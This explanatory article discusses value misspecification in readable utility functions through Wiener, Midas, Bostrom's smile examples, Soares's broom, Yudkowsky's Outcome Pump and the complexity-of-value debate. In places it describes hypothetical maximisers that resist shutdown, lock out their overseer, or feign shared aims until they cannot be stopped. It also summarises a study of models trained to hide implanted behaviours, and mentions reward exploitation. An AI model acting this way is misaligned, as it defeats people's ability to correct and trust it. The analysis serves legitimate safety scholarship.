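# Value misspecification in fully readable utility functions

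## Reading a machine's goal and judging it

Value misspecification, in artificial intelligence, is a difference between the goal a machine has and the goal its designers meant to give it. It can happen whether the goal is hidden inside a trained network or written by the designers as a formula that anyone can read term by term. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines with the wrong purpose, and people have argued since about how much being able to read the purpose helps.

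The standard way to write a goal down is a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the designers built the agent to prefer. The term comes up in economics and decision theory as well as in AI, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes. A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever available action has the highest expected score. To get the expected score of an action, the agent takes each outcome that might follow, multiplies its number by its probability, and adds up the results:

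EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 has an expected score of 9, so a maximiser chooses it over an action certain to score 8. Only U in this formula is the goal, so someone who reads the goal reads U. The probabilities P come from the agent's model of the world, and the actions a are those the agent can take and thinks of.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a reward function instead of a utility function. The reward function scores the system step by step or for a whole run. When programmers write it in code, people can read it as they can a utility function.

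Designers can rarely measure the thing they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write M for the specified objective and G for what the developer wants, so misspecification is M ≠ G. (M and G score trained models, whereas a utility function scores outcomes, but the structure is the same.) *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) traces the mismatch to three sources. The objective may leave out constraints or trade-offs that matter, the proxy may fail to track the intended goal, or the conditions of use may differ from those the objective reflects.

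### Why a written goal looks safer

Most current AI systems have no goal that anyone can look up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They add that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely do not understand which coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have.

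Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, *AuditBench*, that gives some idea of how hard the guessing is. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them further not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, the figure was 58.0%. Tools that looked inside the network did worse. The researchers deliberately made the models hard to question and used a fairly small model as investigator, so the percentages are little guide to any particular commercial system. But the investigator also had the advantages of knowing that there was something to find and having ten guesses.

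If a machine's goal is written down, people don't have to guess it, and some researchers want to build machines this way. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued for "objective-driven AI", meaning systems that plan their actions to fulfil an objective. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) listed as a requirement that such systems be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training after the main run, and the makers of language models rely on it. LeCun drew the same contrast with language models in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. AMI Labs, the company he chairs, says it is building systems that "are controllable and safe".

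The hope behind such designs is that if people write a machine's goal themselves, no part of it is hidden. They can inspect it before they switch the machine on and change whatever is wrong, so the machine ought to be easier to control than a network whose aims they have to infer.

An obvious reply is that a machine may not pursue the goal in its specification. Maier and colleagues call the belief that training yields a model satisfying its stated objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue that it almost surely fails because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution, it learns from a finite sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops short of the optimum. Any one of these limits is enough to prevent the model from satisfying its objective.

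If an agent pursues exactly what its designers wrote, whatever goes wrong must come from what they wrote. Maier and colleagues make this assumption to isolate misspecification, though it describes no leading system today. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that poorly specified objectives in general can cause harm even if the machine has no ill will.

### An invented example

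Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program and gives it one goal, to make the average wait of admitted patients as short as possible. (The hospital and all its numbers are invented.) As a utility function:

U = −(total hours that admitted patients wait) ÷ (number of admitted patients)

The program can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Average wait | Patients treated | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
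| Hire more staff | 2 hours | 100 | −2 |
| Reschedule appointments | 3 hours | 100 | −3 |
| Refuse difficult cases | 0.5 hours | 40 | −0.5 |

The highest score is −0.5, which the program gets by refusing the difficult cases. Sixty people go without treatment, and their absence affects the formula only by shortening the queue. The program has no bug, and every manager has read the one-line formula and could explain each word.

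Without the third plan, the same formula ranks hiring first, as the managers hoped, and looks sound. A manager who reads it while thinking only of hiring and rescheduling will understand it correctly and still approve it, because the flaw shows up only with a plan the manager did not think of.

The missing term is also short to write. Suppose the managers say that treating one patient is worth ten hours of waiting. If the utility function adds ten points for each patient treated and subtracts the total hours waited, hiring scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, rescheduling scores 700 and refusal scores 400 − 20 = 380. Refusal drops from first place to last. The weight need not be exactly ten, since any weight above three hours per patient puts hiring ahead of refusal. The repair is easy, but the managers know to make it only because someone has shown them the refusal plan.

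All three sources of mismatch in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* fit this case. The formula gives no credit for treating people, and the average wait is a poor proxy for good care. The managers may also have taken the formula from a clinic that had to accept everyone who came.

### Three senses of reading a goal

"We can read the machine's goal" may mean that people can see the formula, that they understand its terms (for instance, that "admitted" leaves out anyone the hospital turns away), or that they know which outcome scores highest. The hospital's managers could see the formula and understood its terms, but they did not know which plan would score highest. They would need to know that for a readable goal to make the machine easier to control, as people hope.

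With only three plans to compare, a careful reader would probably have stopped at the word "admitted" and asked about refusals. But which outcome wins also depends on which actions are available and what each would lead to, and U includes neither. A reader can understand every term in U and still lack most of what they need to identify the winning outcome.

Even a reader who has all of that information may not be able to work out the answer. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun distinguishes checking whether a proposed solution is good from searching for the best one. In the 1950s, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that a way of checking solutions was nearly enough to solve any problem. They had not realised that the search is usually intractable. LeCun's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through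 a set of cities. The goal fits in one sentence, and anyone with a ruler can measure a given route on a map. Yet ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 61 million billion. Clever algorithms avoid listing them all, but reading the goal is not enough to find the shortest route.

A search that is too hard for people may also be too hard for the machine, which will then use the best plan it finds instead of the true maximum. Anyone reading the formula then has to predict where the machine's search will end, which is harder to work out than the maximum itself. Designers also usually build such a machine because it searches better than they do. They want it to find plans they missed, but nobody has checked the goal against those plans.

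*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further, concluding that specifying a mathematically complete utility function is "fundamentally *impossible*" because no physically possible computer could map and evaluate every possibility. This seems too strong if a complete function is just a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The hospital's one-line formula scores any day on which the hospital admits at least one patient, including days that nobody has imagined, without listing them. But nobody can go through all those scores to check whether they are right.

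Even when the winning outcome is known, someone has to judge whether it is good. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people actually want and what consequences actions will have. A target that changes over time adds a further difficulty. The hospital case is easy to judge because hardly anyone would defend the refusals once they saw them, but real cases may be harder.

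### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what people want. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version from 1984, in which validation means checking whether we are building the right product and verification means checking whether we are building the product right. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applied the distinction to AI, and described the task of validity as ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not have unwanted behaviours and consequences.

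The hospital's program would pass the strictest verification. An engineer could prove mathematically that it always returns the plan with the shortest average wait, and the proof would hold even on the day it turns sixty people away. Assuming that the agent pursues exactly what its designers wrote gives us perfect verification but no validation. Song and colleagues make a similar point about the simplest case, a single person with fixed and well-defined preferences. Even then, subtle errors in the specification can produce unacceptable results if the system rigidly optimises for the literal text.

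In ordinary software, validation happens largely at the end, when the product's future users try it and say whether it does what they need. This works because they can watch it run and send it back. One point in dispute is whether they could do the same with a capable maximiser.

### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone in the debate denies that people can read a goal and still get it wrong, but they disagree about how much follows from this. Among the pessimists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal as stated in a way that violates its designers' intentions, and others add that human values are too complex to write down in a short rule and too fragile to survive small omissions. Some critics reply that people can correct a goal they can read, and others that values are simpler, or errors less harmful, than the pessimists claim.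 Still others would have the goal refer to human judgement instead of listing what humans value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related doubt, that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent agent would need to receive its goals so literally. Its author told a current model to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the model recognised that saving lives and preventing suffering mattered too. That model was not a maximiser of the literal words, so the test is more relevant to which machines people will build than to what a maximiser would do. These positions differ on three questions of fact: whether people can tell from a written goal what it will bring about, how much is lost when the goal leaves something out, and whether people find and repair mistakes in coded goals in time. On the last question, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models in many subfields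 of AI learn to exploit their reward functions, which suggests that the mistakes are common but does not show how long they last.

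## Why a goal anyone can read may still be the wrong one

Norbert Wiener drew his warning partly from programs that played board games. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. There was nothing mysterious about how such programs chose their moves. As Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, explained a few years later, a game machine can give each legal move a "figure of merit", based on things like pieces won and squares commanded, and play the move with the largest figure. A learning program also adjusts the weights in the light of past games. People could read the list of factors, and the program's tactics still surprised them. (Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, rejected the conclusions that Wiener drew from it.)

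### A purpose nobody can take back

Wiener thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The machine would have to learn from a war game with written rules for who wins. Wiener warned that if those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival.

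The scoring rules of a war game are about as readable as a goal can be, since officers have to play by them. But a player who loses a city loses only the points that the designers thought to deduct, so the score may leave out much of the harm that losing a real city would cause.

In Wiener's other industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The goal he programmed, written as a utility function, was U = bottles made, but he wanted bottles he could sell. As long as customers bought every bottle, he had no reason to notice the difference.

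Wiener saw the same pattern in old tales about magic. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. He soon learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending him £200 as consolation.

The broom is a better model of a maximiser than the monkey's paw is. A machine whose goal was to get a man £200 would take whatever route was most likely to produce the money, and there is no particular reason for that route to include his son's death. The death in the story depends on a force that picks the cruel route on purpose. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book, one participant distinguishes genies that set out to trick people from agents that do exactly what the goal requires and cause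 harm as a side effect. The argument about readable goals requires only the second kind of agent.

Wiener's conclusion applies when people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere. They must then make certain beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". A wrong purpose matters less if they can step in, but Wiener thought that an off switch was not enough, because people have to know when to use it. He compared people who lack that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they do not feel where their limbs are. The factory owner could have halted production on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

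### A wish granted exactly

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. According to a book review for AI and Faith, in Russell's version the king found out too late that "everything" included his food, drink and family, and he died miserable and starving.

Midas and the god who granted his wish both understood every word of it. The wish went wrong because what he asked for was different from what he wanted, not because anyone tricked him or anything malfunctioned.

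Russell expects the standard way of building AI to become less and less tenable in practice, because objectives are hard to specify "completely and correctly". In his mathematical description of the problem, a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them. Optimising the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible.

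Suppose Midas's palace holds 100 objects, ten of them loaves of bread, and his utility function counts the objects made of gold. He scores 90 if he turns everything except the bread to gold. Turning the loaves to gold too raises his score to the maximum of 100 but leaves him nothing to eat. This happens because a loaf earns no points and a gold object earns one, even though the function doesn't penalize bread. Russell's "often" is a fair qualification, because the same function would leave the loaves alone if bread could not turn to gold. Leaving something out of a goal does damage when the machine can get a higher score by using it up.

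Russell told the Future of Life Institute that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure he wanted everything he touched to turn to gold, including his food, drink and relatives. But a robot whose only goal was to maximise the number of gold objects would have no reason to ask. Russell wants to build machines with a different sort of goal, which would lead them to treat a request as evidence of what people want but "not ground truth", as he told the institute on another occasion.

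### Repairing "make us smile"

Programmers can word a goal more carefully, as Midas could have worded his wish, but Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation are meant to show how hard this is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he notes that a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness cannot just type the word, since programming languages have no such term. The programmer has to define happiness, ultimately in mathematical operators and memory addresses. A visible stand-in such as smiling looks easier to define.

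In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's smile example. Programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal "make us smile" and imagine it telling jokes. Instead, the machine paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile, because this is more efficient. The programmers then forbid it from directly interfering with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom also considers replacing smiles with what they stand for, using the goal "make us happy". The machine then implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop".

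Replacing smiles with happiness is the less bad of the two repairs, because it brings the goal closer to what the programmers care about. Adding a rule about facial muscles forbids one method and leaves the proxy unchanged, so every other way of forcing a smile is still allowed. The people with electrodes do feel happy, and someone who thinks that pleasure is all that matters might not call this a failure. Most people would call it one, because they also want to live their own lives and the new goal has no term for that.

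Bostrom argues that programmers miss such outcomes because people have innate and learned filters that keep them from considering plans too far from anything they would do. A machine may have no such filters, so a plan that people find perverse may be just another efficient option for it. He adds that his examples are a tiny sample, and that there may be perverse instantiations no one can now think of.

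In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested building simple machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, asked whether such a machine, if it became superintelligent, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it.

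Hibbard's recogniser would learn its idea of happiness from examples, so nobody would have written the goal in a form people could read. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether machines learn the concept their teachers intend. But in *Magical Categories*, his 2008 reply, Yudkowsky also supposes that the machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. This argument applies equally to a written goal. The definition of a smile is correct, but the goal is still wrong because the designers wanted people to have reasons to smile.

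Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning and people's agreement would reinforce it. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine could make things that it would classify as people agreeing.

### Why the broom keeps pouring

Midas and the smile machine both have goals without a natural stopping point. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, argued in a talk at Google that a modest goal can go wrong too. He used the sorcerer's apprentice as Disney tells it in *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program for the broom, with a one-line utility function:

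U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is not

The program estimates the expected score of as many actions as it has time to consider, and outputs one that scores high.

Soares finds two faults in this program. The first is that the utility function leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry workshop and nobody drowning. The second is that the goal is less limited than it looks. A full cauldron is worth 1 and extra water adds nothing to that, but the broom maximises the *expected* score, and it is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim.

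Suppose the broom estimates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, so its expected score is 0.999. If another bucket would raise the probability to 99.95% (an invented figure), the expected score would rise to 0.9995. The gain is only 0.0005, but Mickey's function subtracts nothing for flooding the workshop, so the broom pours. It can repeat this calculation as long as it has more water and isn't certain the cauldron is full.

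The two faults depend on each other. If Mickey had subtracted 0.01 for a flooded workshop, a bucket that was sure to cause a flood would lower the expected score to 0.9895, and the broom would stop. Any penalty above 0.0005 would be enough. But pouring is only one way to become slightly more certain. The broom might also build a second cauldron wall, or lock Mickey out of the room so that he can't tip the water out, and he needs a suitable penalty for each of these too. Soares notes that switching the broom off would also lower its expected score, so a broom clever enough to see this would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

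Bostrom makes the same argument about a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never assign zero probability to having miscounted, so it keeps making paperclips or builds a huge computer to check. He also considers letting the machine stop once it is, say, 95% sure of success. In Danaher's account, he replies that nothing guarantees the machine will reach 95% in a way that people would find sensible. This argument is weaker than the first because it shows only that the goal doesn't rule out extreme actions, not that the machine has a reason to take them.

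### A rescue by the Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, so a bad result can't be blamed on stupidity or stubbornness, as the broom's might be. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The user can also write a function that grades outcomes. The higher an outcome's grade, the less likely the device is to reset time, so highly graded futures become more likely.

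In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. You hold up a photograph so that it can pick out her body, and you write a function that makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building's former centre at great speed.

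You chose distance because in any rescue you would think of, your mother is safer the further she gets from the fire. Yudkowsky explains the mistake much as Bostrom does. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a safe wish because people never consider the plans they would hate most.

You might then patch the function by ruling out futures in which the building's materials are scattered over a large volume. In Yudkowsky's next version, your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The explosion was bad because it killed her, but the patch rules out only the explosion and still allows other deaths. Forbidding her death would be a better patch, though Yudkowsky points out that you also care whether she is badly burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether somebody else dies in it. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human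 morality, which is a claim about how complex human values are.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every function automatically includes an enormous penalty for futures in which you press it. This is a cleverer safeguard than a patch because you only have to recognise a problem when it happens, not foresee it. But in the story, a flaming beam falls on you as you reach for the button. Pressing the button is only a proxy for regret, so a future in which you die before you can press it avoids the penalty, just like one in which you are satisfied.

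Yudkowsky stipulates the explosion. Whether a real pump would be more likely to produce an explosion or a passing firefighter depends on how probable each was beforehand and how steeply the function rewards distance.

### The argument in steps

The stories have an argument in common, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The written goal leaves out something that its designers want, or puts a proxy in its place. The bottle factory's goal has no term for sales, and Midas's wish makes no exception for bread.
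2. The machine picks whichever available action has the highest expected score, even if the gain is tiny. This is why the broom keeps pouring.
3. Some available action scores higher than anything the designers had in mind, and ruins something that they left out. Examples are the frozen smiles and the exploding building.
4. The designers do not notice this action when they read the goal, because they think of the plans that they would use themselves. The failed repairs to "make us smile" and to the Outcome Pump illustrate this.
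5. Nobody stops the machine or corrects its goal before the damage is done. Wiener's war machine is an example, as is the user who cannot reach the Regret Button.

Designers can read a goal, understand every term, approve it, and still get a result they consider terrible.

The first step is true of almost any goal that people write, and does no harm by itself. The second is just the definition of a maximiser. The stories depend on the third and fourth, and the first four steps together are enough to show that reading a goal is not the same as validating it. The fifth turns a mistake into a disaster, because without it the designers would get an unpleasant surprise and fix the formula.

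The story of Midas is a counterexample to the claim that faithfully pursuing a readable goal always brings what its designers wanted. One consistent counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so it doesn't matter that his power was magical.

Stories are much worse evidence of how often such things would happen, because the author decides which actions are available, which one scores highest, and whether anyone intervenes in time. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of all Bostrom's possibilities, since the outlandish ones may or may not become probable once there is advanced AI. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, complains that the scenarios rest on a few questionable concepts that "only cite each other for support". Even an apparently factual example may be unreliable. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky retells a well-known tale about a US Army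 neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He says he has never found the original source and that the tale may not be true.

The stories are also some evidence against the fourth step. In each, a person thought up the disastrous plan by considering the goal, without superintelligent help, as Bostrom did with facial paralysis. This suggests that readers who look for perverse plans can find many of them before anyone builds the machine. Bostrom may be right that there are others nobody can think of, but no storyteller can give an example of one.

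### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

Hibbard's answer about the smiley faces contains an objection that has come up ever since: a machine clever enough to rebuild the galaxy would surely know that people did not mean for it to make smiley faces.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is one of the critics associated with this objection, although *Superintelligence 12* quotes him on a different question, whether intelligent machines would want to dominate people. Pinker sees no reason why they should, since goals are separate from intelligence and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a good reply to people who expect intelligence itself to make machines power-hungry, but it does not help with a wrong goal. If goals are separate from intelligence, making a machine smarter will not give it the goal its designers intended.

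Loosemore, an AI researcher, argues the objection at length. The scenario in his title is an AI that is supposed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. When its programmers protest that they didn't intend this, the scenario only works if the AI replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks this makes no sense for an intelligent machine. Such a machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. A protest from its builders is a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. To dismiss the protest, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls treating them this way the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

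Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of this in 2013 by saying that the genie knows, but doesn't care. A superintelligence may understand what people meant better than they do themselves, but that understanding is part of its picture of the world and doesn't change its utility function. In the expected-score formula, the machine's knowledge of people's intentions goes into the probabilities P, not the utility function U.

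Bostrom likewise writes that his machine "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal is to make people happy, and what the programmers meant matters to it only as useful information. It might even find out what they meant in order to pretend to share their aim until they could no longer stop it. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) objected to the idea that a machine receives its code, looks it over and hands it back if something seems wrong. He wrote, "The AI *is* the code." In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he said that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted".

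For a maximiser with a fixed formula, I think Bensinger's answer succeeds, and the hospital program shows why.

Suppose the program knows it makes mistakes, and the managers protest when it starts refusing difficult cases. It should then check whether the refusals really shorten the average wait, and it will find that they do. The protest is good evidence of what the managers wanted, but the formula has no term for that. However much the program doubts its own reasoning, it ends up with the same plan. Loosemore's contradiction would arise only if the program's goal were to do what its programmers intended, but its goal is to shorten the average wait.

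Loosemore is more persuasive about checks. Yudkowsky had discussed adding code that compares the machine's goal with its programmers' intentions, and had warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. The two men have different rules in mind. Rewiring would serve a goal of maximising satisfaction, but it would break a rule that the machine may do nothing without prior approval. The danger therefore depends on how designers write the check, and they may not manage to write one without gaps.

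Loosemore also points out that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the kind in the stories, while about seven billion human minds work by weighing many weak constraints at once. That is a reason to doubt that people will build such maximisers, but it does not change how a maximiser would behave if someone built it.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) takes another route, starting from premises that Bostrom accepts. He observes that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. Since programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, the machine has to learn the details of its goal. Petersen thinks it would do this by making its beliefs and aims cohere. A coherent agent treats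 its future selves and successors as carrying on its own purposes. By the same logic, it should see itself as carrying on the purposes of its makers, who wanted paperclips they could use. If the machine extends this reasoning to everybody's purposes, it is, in his view, reasoning ethically.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically turn out ethical at only about 30%. He concedes that his argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as a clip of a certain alloy, shape and size. A machine that maximised the number of such clips would leave people "in serious trouble". This exception matters for readable goals because, on Petersen's account, a machine consults its makers' intentions when its goal is unfinished. If they have written out every term, it has no reason to consult them.

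Designers could instead make "do what we mean" the goal, but Bensinger replies that somebody still has to write that goal in code before the machine is clever enough to help. His point about timing is weaker now, because language models already understand ordinary requests well, and designers can use that understanding while deciding what goal to give a more powerful system. They still have to connect the understanding to the goal. In a note added to the Outcome Pump story in 2024, Yudkowsky says he meant it to show how complex human values are, and so how much designers would have to build into a machine's goal. He says he never meant it to show that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict those values.

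## Why human values are hard to write down

How much designers would have to build into the goal depends on how far human values can be compressed. Mathematicians measure compressibility with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million-letter text that repeats "ab" 500,000 times has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because the 18-character program `print("ab"*500000)` produces it. If a coin toss decides whether each letter is "a" or "b", there is almost certainly no program for the text much shorter than a record of the tosses, which takes up about 125,000 bytes.

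Finding a short program that produces a text proves that the text is simple, but no general method can prove that a text has no such program. Even a text that looks random may have one. For example, a few lines of code can produce the first million digits of pi, which seem as random as coin tosses.

The complexity of value is the thesis that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules cannot sum them up (*Complexity of value*, on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI). *Complexity of value* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the thesis for a machine whose designers must finish its goal before they switch it on, and which can learn nothing more from people afterwards. The goal must then contain a large amount of data, and a machine with a simple goal "won't do acceptably right things in our universe". The thesis does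 not cover goals that refer to people's judgement instead of listing what they value.

The claim that human values are hard to write down goes further than the claim that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good goals. Even if machines don't become good automatically, a good goal might still be short and easy to write.

The thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity may be false if taken literally, because the measure ignores how long a program runs. Arbital describes a tiny program that replays evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one that resembles humanity. If such a program can pick out human values, they have low Kolmogorov complexity. But nobody has the computing power to run it, and running it would mean creating and destroying all those minds. Arbital therefore limits the thesis to practical and morally acceptable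 ways of building AI. A short formula is useful to someone writing a goal only if they can find it, run it and rely on it.

### Frankena's list

Both accounts use a list from philosopher William Frankena's textbook. Its eighteen entries include life and consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes it as one of the most comprehensive lists of things that are good for their own sake. It includes the answer of almost any philosopher who has addressed the question, but it has no explicit entry for wilderness or animal species, which a growing number of people think valuable in themselves.

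Arbital and the LessWrong wiki introduce the entries in Frankena's list as things that many cultures and people seem to value. In *Ethics*, Frankena presents them as candidates that philosophers had considered when asking what it is rational to want for its own sake. He adds that the entries overlap and that there could be others, so counting them is a poor way to measure how complex values are.

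Frankena also partly shortened the list. He suggested that its entries, except those about the overall pattern of a good life, are good because of some kind of satisfaction, some kind of excellence, or both. This makes the list much shorter in English, but it would help a programmer much less. Excellence means meeting a standard that suits the activity, and the standards for gymnastics, science and art have little in common, so someone would still have to write each one.

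He also thought that kinds of satisfaction such as contentment and beatitude have no common measure, which rules out a purely quantitative calculus of value. If he is right, a utility function has a worse problem than its length, because it must give every outcome a single number.

The list also leaves out limits on how people may pursue these goods. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) discusses duties that can make it wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. Some philosophers explain this by positing a duty to promote life and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. A designer who agrees has to write down how far the machine must respect each good, as well as how much of it to bring about.

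### Other routes to the same end

The list of values would be shorter if most of them were only means to one of the others. Freedom tends to make people happier, for example, so a machine that maximised happiness might give people freedom even if its utility function had no term for it. Arbital responds by looking for other ways to reach the same end.

Suppose a person's happiness is 6 now, 7 with more freedom, and 10 if a machine directly stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. A machine built to maximize happiness that can only change the law will choose freedom. Once it can operate on brains, it will choose the stimulation, and the person's freedom will no longer add anything to its score.

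The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more unusual reduction at a conference in 2009. He wanted a machine to get steadily better at compressing the data from its senses, and he expected this goal to motivate science and art. Science does compress data, because one law of physics can replace many observations. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the machine could do better by building a device that encrypts very regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the machine has the key, and then it can compress them to almost nothing. It can repeat this forever without learning anything about the universe.

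These examples show that a powerful machine pursuing one good would not necessarily produce another. Showing that people value the other good for its own sake also requires knowing how they judge the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written about what has value in itself have not thought that pleasure is all that matters. G. E. Moore, for example, thought it absurd to prefer a world with only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty.

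### Explaining happiness to a machine

Arbital supports the complexity of value thesis with three narrower propositions: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. Intrinsic complexity means that values consist of many independent facts, which no simple rule generates.

Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an imagined conversation in which someone explains "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person living in a simulation. When the human explains that relationships should be real and not just seem real, the machine asks what a good relationship is.

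Each question comes up because the answer doesn't follow from the earlier answers. Arbital calls this "a very bad example", and since the conversation is made up, it doesn't show how many questions there would be. A machine that had read a lot about people might guess many of the answers, but it would be using facts it had learned elsewhere. Designers who write the goal by hand have to supply those facts themselves.

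Even a single entry on Frankena's list of values can take a lot of detail to specify. Suppose a programmer tries to capture "adventure and novelty" with a penalty for repetition. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that people don't normally get bored with breathing, or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But playing one level of a video game until the end of time would be boring, even if the colours of the pixels changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky suggests that a key element is whether the activity is still teaching you something. That is a better test than counting repetitions, but the programmer would then have to define "teaching".

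According to Arbital, coding worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as hand-coding a rule that recognises cats in pictures, which it considers impossible. Programs that learn from examples now recognise cats easily, so complexity may be much less of an obstacle to learning values than to writing them down. But these programs typically store what they have learned as millions of numbers that nobody can read as a definition of a cat. If the same is true of values, designers may have to choose between a readable goal and an accurate one.

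### Are values like a random string?

Incompressibility means that human values can't be reduced to a simple principle, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce outcomes of high value either. The main reason Arbital gives for expecting this is a counting argument.

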